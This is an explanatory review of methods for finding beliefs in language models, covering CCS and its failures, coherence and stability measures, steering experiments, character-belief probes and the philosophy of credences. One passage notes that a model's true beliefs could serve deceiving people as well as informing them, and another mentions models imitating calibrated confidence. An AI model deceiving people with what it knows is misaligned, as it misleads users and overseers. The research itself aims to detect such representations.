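The CCS loss does not refer to truth. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) prove in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that a probe that tracks any yes/no property of a question can achieve the lowest possible loss. For example, a probe could give 1 to the "yes" text and 0 to the "no" text when the question has an even number of letters, and the reverse when it has an odd number. The two probabilities always sum to one and the smaller is always zero, so the loss is zero for every question.

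The proof shows that such a probe exists as a mathematical function, but not that a linear probe could compute it from the hidden states or that training would find it. Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran experiments, mostly on Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. They took prompts asking whether a film review was positive or negative and added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end. CCS's accuracy at classifying the reviews fell to 50%, and many of its probes instead perfectly separated the prompts ending in "Banana" from those ending in "Shed".

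Both texts in a pair contain the same added word but have different labels, so the combination of word and label differs between them. A probe can therefore satisfy the loss by calling "positive" true in the Banana prompts and "negative" true in the Shed prompts, without using any information about the film.

In a more realistic version, the prompt contained "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative", again at random. The probes learned to predict Alice's opinion. Farquhar and colleagues caution that the probes may detect only whether the final label repeats the word in the sentence about Alice, rather than represent an opinion.

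That explanation doesn't fit their next experiment, where the prompt never stated Alice's view of the final text, but its earlier examples showed her misclassifying every text about a company because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes answered as Alice would on texts about companies and classified texts on other topics correctly. These probes differed from the rest only in their random starting weights.

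Levinstein and Herrmann found a simpler failure when they used CCS on plain sentences and their negations. The probe learned to detect "not", despite the subtraction meant to prevent this. Its loss was very low, between 0.003 and 0.013, but its accuracy was only 50% to 57%. At the last layer, its average probability was 97% for sentences without a negation and 4% for sentences with one, although about half of each kind were true.

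Labels help in such cases. Farquhar and colleagues report that ordinary logistic regression, which uses labels, worked well in all their experiments, so the hidden states still contained the right answers even though coherence alone didn't identify them.

### Coherence over many related claims

A natural response is to check more than one claim and its negation. Hess and Levine (2024), in *How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs*, call a set of probabilities coherent if a single probability distribution could produce all of them. They measure the incoherence of a set $q_1,\dots,q_n$ by its distance from the nearest coherent set:

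$$L^*(q)=\min_{p\ \text{coherent}}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(p_i,q_i)$$

Here $\ell$ is some measure of the difference between two probabilities. With $\ell=2(p-q)^2$ and just a claim and its negation, $L^*$ reduces to the first term of the CCS loss.

Suppose a probe gives 70% to "Canberra is the capital", 60% to "Canberra is inland" and 20% to the claim that it is both. Even if the probe's probabilities for each claim and its negation add up to 100%, these three are incoherent, because the first two imply that the third is at least 30%. The nearest coherent probabilities, measured by squared differences, are about 67%, 57% and 23%. Hess and Levine cite a theorem by Predd and colleagues which implies that the corrected probabilities get a better Brier score than the originals whatever the facts about Canberra are.

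They suggest training several probes at once, on different layers and on different wordings of many related claims, and penalising incoherence across the probes' outputs. If the incoherence stays low, one might say the model has beliefs about those claims. If it stays high, either the model has no such beliefs or the probes have missed them. The second term of the CCS loss, which penalises probabilities near 50%, also needs replacing, since a consistent 50% is a reasonable belief about a coin toss. They discuss several substitutes.

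Checking more claims would rule out some probes that track something other than truth. For example, the probe for "not" would give high probabilities to both "Canberra is the capital" and "Sydney is the capital", which can't both be true. But checking more claims can't rule out every such probe because, as Herrmann and Levinstein note, "true in some other possible world" obeys every law of logic that "true" does.

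### Beliefs that survive other beliefs

Dies and colleagues start from a different idea in epistemology, that a belief should hold up when combined with other things one doesn't reject. If a model also finds it plausible that Oslo is in Sweden, its belief that Oslo is in Norway is less secure than its belief that Paris is in France, even if both have the same probability. Their graded stability of a belief $P$ is

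$$\gamma(P)=\frac{\text{number of statements } x \text{ for which } \Pr(P\mid x)>t}{\text{number of statements } x}$$

where $x$ runs over all the other statements that the model doesn't disbelieve, and $t$ is a threshold for belief.

The beliefs are the statements that the probe described earlier classifies as true. That probe is trained on statements labelled true, false or neither, and its probabilities are calibrated on a second labelled set. The value of $t$ is the lowest probability of "true" among the beliefs. Another probe, trained on sentences of the form "Given x, P", is used for $\Pr(P\mid x)$.

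Suppose there are three beliefs, with probabilities of 95%, 80% and 40%, so $t$ is 40%. If the strongest belief has probabilities of 90%, 70%, 45% and 35% given each of four other statements, its stability is 3/4, because three of the four are above $t$. Raising the weakest belief's probability to 79% would raise $t$ to 79% and lower the strongest belief's stability to 1/4, even though nothing about the strongest belief had changed. Dies and colleagues therefore advise against comparing absolute stability values between different probes or ways of estimating $\Pr(P\mid x)$.

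The procedure also presupposes part of what it measures, because it uses a probe trained on whether statements are true to identify which ones the model believes. If the model firmly but wrongly believed something about a city in the training set, training would penalise the probe for detecting that belief. Calibration doesn't help, because it fits the probabilities to the same kind of labels.

The probe for "Given x, P" has a similar problem. In its training data, such a sentence has the same label as $P$ if $x$ is true or neither, and the label "neither" if $x$ is false. For a true $P$, the label therefore depends only on $x$. A probe that reproduced these labels perfectly would give every true belief in a subject area the same stability, so all the differences between true beliefs come from the probe's errors in predicting its labels.

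Those departures may still reflect something in the model. Statements that were unusually stable or fragile for their probability in one model tended to be so in others, with positive correlations in 99% of pairs of models. Dies and colleagues acknowledge that this could come from the statements themselves or from using the same method on every model. The probabilities were also close to coherent. For a typical pair of statements, adjusting each probability by about 1.5 to 6 percentage points was enough to make them coherent. The labels may explain this, because they are coherent by construction and a probe that fits them will be nearly coherent as well.

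The case therefore depends mostly on the experiment in which users argued with the models, because it measures behaviour without the probe. Less stable beliefs usually moved more, but the typical difference was only 1 to 3 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval was entirely above zero in only 11 of the 36 combinations of model and subject. Dies and colleagues describe the probabilities as estimates of a model's support for a claim, and say that calibration doesn't establish that they are the model's credences.

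### Erasing or shifting the probed direction

Whether a model uses what a probe reads is a question about cause and effect. A researcher can erase a probe's direction, as causal basis extraction does for a lens, and let the remaining layers run on the altered hidden state:

$$h'=h-\big[(h-\mu)\cdot u\big]u,\qquad u=\frac{w}{\lVert w\rVert}$$

where $\mu$ is the average hidden state and $w$ the probe's weights. To shift the hidden state instead, the researcher adds a multiple of $w$. Adding $\delta w/\lVert w\rVert^2$ raises a logistic probe's score by exactly $\delta$.

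Herrmann and Levinstein describe a shifting test run by Marks and Tegmark, who asked a model whether a statement such as "Paris is in France" was true. They moved the model's hidden states from the "true" side to the "false" side, or the reverse, and compared the probabilities of the words "True" and "False" before and after. If the model's answers get systematically worse, that is evidence that it was using the direction of the shift to represent truth.

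The direction might also just make the word "False" more likely, so it helps to look for effects on other tasks. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine shifting a model's representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false, then asking whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple into the rain. If the direction represents belief, the model should stop recommending the umbrella. Or a researcher could shift "75 is bigger than 50" towards false and ask whether to buy a $50 or a $75 record player to save money. The model should then choose the $75 one and explain that it is cheaper.

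Such predictions are harder to make for belief than for grammar. If a researcher changes a noun from plural to singular inside a model, the next verb should change from "are" to "is", whereas the effect of a belief depends on what else the model is doing. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that true beliefs help with deceiving people as well as with informing them, and the two uses would produce very different texts.

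For similar reasons, a null result leaves a lot open. Suppose that erasing the direction changes nothing:

- The model may hold the same information elsewhere, or compute it again in a later layer.
- The probe's direction may be correlated with the one the model uses without being the same.
- The task may not depend on the belief, just as swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed which author a model named but not the language it wrote in.
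- The answer may hide a real effect. If a model leans so far towards YES that every margin is well above zero, its belief could change a good deal before it said NO.

Recording the margin as well as the answer deals with the last possibility. Repeating the test at several layers and on several tasks makes the other possibilities less likely. A direction that never affected anything would be a poor candidate for a belief, but one null result shows only that a particular change at a particular place didn't alter a particular kind of output, not that the model has no belief about the matter.

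### Shifting a probability by degrees

Passing these tests would show that the model uses a direction, but not that the probe's probability is right. Doubling the Sydney probe's weights and constant lowers its output from 30% to about 15% without changing the direction, so erasing the direction can't show which probability is better. To find out, a researcher has to vary the probability in small steps and check whether the model's behaviour changes to match.

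Raising the Sydney probe's score by about 1.25 moves its probability from 30% to 60%, and raising it by about 3.04 moves it from 30% to 90%. Suppose the researcher offers the model two bets that each pay $1 if Sydney is the capital, one costing 50 cents and the other 80 cents. If the probe's probability is the model's credence, and the model tries to make money, it should refuse both bets at 30%, accept only the cheaper one at 60% and accept both at 90%. If it accepts both at 60%, the probe's direction affects the model's choices, but the probe's scale is wrong.

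Existing experiments provide parts of this test. When Miao and Ungar steered stated confidence, the stated percentage rose roughly linearly with steering strength in all their models and datasets. But a credence should also affect choices, and a direction could control which percentage a model writes without affecting anything else it does.

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) examines Gemma 3 27B's choice between answering a question and abstaining. The researchers computed a steering direction by contrasting cases where the model's confidence in its best answer was far above its confidence in abstaining with cases where it was not. The abstention rate fell almost linearly, from 66.5% under the strongest steering towards low confidence to 7.0% under the strongest steering towards high confidence.

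This is good evidence that the direction controls abstention by degrees. But the researchers defined confidence partly by the model's probability of abstaining, so steering along this direction may change the choice directly rather than through a credence that informs it. Steering along a direction fitted only to the probability that the answer is correct would be a more convincing test.

An orderly response can also mislead if researchers look at only half of the cases. In one condition of *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), the true answer on each trial was either 1 or 0. Increasing the push along a truth direction raised the share of truthful answers from 37% to 52% on trials where the truth was 1. This rise doesn't show that the push made the model more truthful overall. In tests on Gemma-9B, a push that made the model more truthful when the truth was 1 made it less truthful when the truth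 was 0, and the opposite push did the reverse.

We would expect this if the push had changed the model's belief about the answer to 1, but also if it had merely favoured answering 1. The paper leaves the causal interpretation unresolved. Changing the question could help distinguish these explanations. If the model believes more strongly that Sydney is the capital, it should answer "yes" more often to "Is Sydney the capital?" and "no" more often to "Is some other city the capital?", whereas a push towards the word "yes" should make it answer "yes" more often to both.

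### Whose belief is it?

A direction could pass all of these tests and still represent someone else's belief rather than the model's. Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) gave Mistral-7B short stories in which a character might not notice a change. In one, a barista named Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. If Noor doesn't see the swap, she believes "The pitcher contains oat milk" even though it is false.

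The researchers trained one set of probes to predict whether such statements were true in the story, and another to predict whether the character believed them. Each probe used the output of a single attention head, one of the parallel units that make up an attention step. Probes on many heads could predict whether a statement was true. Probes on most heads did no better than guessing at the character's belief, but those on a group of heads in the middle layers predicted it with over 80% accuracy. The outputs of some of these heads distinguished all four combinations of whether a statement was true and whether the character believed it.

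They also changed these representations. When a character had a false belief, the unaltered model correctly said what the character believed in only 33% of cases. Pushing its activations towards "the character believes this, but it is false" raised this to 66%, but lowered accuracy from 95% to 85% for characters with true beliefs. A random push left accuracy on false beliefs at 33%. A push towards "the character believes this" gave 30%, so a probe's direction doesn't always have the effect its label suggests.

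The model therefore seems to use a representation of what a character believes, at least when answering questions about that character. So showing that a model uses a representation of a belief isn't enough to establish that the belief is the model's own. Zhu and colleagues treat the output of the probe for what is true in the story as the model's own belief, but this is debatable. The pitcher exists only in the story, and a reader can keep track of what is in it without believing that it exists.

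Farquhar and colleagues expect large models to represent many such viewpoints, because features for what political groups, cultures and famous people believe would help predict text from the internet. These viewpoints tend to be coherent, and they are also accurate on most everyday facts, so researchers need claims on which the viewpoints disagree to tell them apart. Nearly everyone believes that Paris is the capital of France, so that claim doesn't help. "Sydney is the capital of Australia" is more useful because it is a common mistake, and a story about someone who makes that mistake would add a character's view.

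### The dispute over credences

Some critics think a language model has no beliefs for a probe to find. Shanahan argued in 2022 that a bare language model only models which words tend to follow which, so it doesn't judge what is true. Levinstein and Herrmann reply that this confuses what training rewards with how a model achieves it. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, not for true beliefs, but humans track the truth in many areas because doing so helps them survive and reproduce. Tracking the truth might likewise help a model predict text. They conclude that a language model could have beliefs, and they regard whether any model does as an empirical question.

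Keeling and Street (2024) focus on credences, or degrees of confidence, in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*. They argue that researchers who attribute confidence to a model generally mean it literally. Many of these researchers want honest models and worry that a model could produce calibrated numbers just by imitating a calibrated person. That worry makes sense only if the model might have its own confidence to report.

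Philosophers have disagreed about what counts as having a credence, or degree of belief, since long before language models existed. Behaviourists regard credences as numbers that make sense of an agent's choices. If a person's preferences between bets are consistent enough, a theorem by Savage derives from them a unique set of credences and a measure of how much the person values each outcome. Mentalists regard credences as real states of mind that cause the choices. Keeling and Street think language model researchers usually mean the mentalist kind, because these researchers hope to learn how the model works.

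The best argument that language models have degrees of confidence is that these would explain what models can do. For example, a model can move through an imaginary environment by typing "move left" and "move right", then describe the layout. Degrees of confidence about the layout would explain this, but so might statistical patterns in text. Keeling and Street count successful truth probes as some evidence for belief, though not strong evidence. A probe would also succeed if the model had desires that happened to be strongest for true statements. And a model could represent statements as true or false in a belief-like way without attaching a degree of confidence to each.

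They are equally doubtful about reading credences from output probabilities. Comparing the total probability of the spellings of "yes" with that of the spellings of "no" omits answers such as "probably" and "unsure", which also express an attitude to the claim. If "yes" has a probability of 70% and "probably" has 12%, both the numbers and the words indicate confidence, and there is no obvious way to combine them. Repeated sampling at temperature 1 avoids some distortions, but they see no established reason why the resulting frequencies should reveal a credence. They conclude that language models plausibly have credences, that the evidence is inconclusive, and that common ways of measuring credences may be wrong even if credences exist.

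Keeling and Street noted that researchers at the time were not basing their claims on consistent choices. The 2026 study that inferred a latent belief from 16 responses does offer evidence of consistent choices, since GPT-5.6 Terra changed its decisions close to the cut-offs that its inferred belief implied. A behaviourist could reasonably attribute credences to that model, at least on the questions in the study, but a mentalist would still want to find the internal state that produced the decisions.

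Interventions could also help with the objection about desires, because beliefs and desires have different effects. In the umbrella example, weakening the belief that umbrellas keep people dry should change which object the model recommends to someone who wants to stay dry. Weakening a desire for people to stay dry should weaken its preference between the objects, but the model should still answer correctly when asked what an umbrella does.
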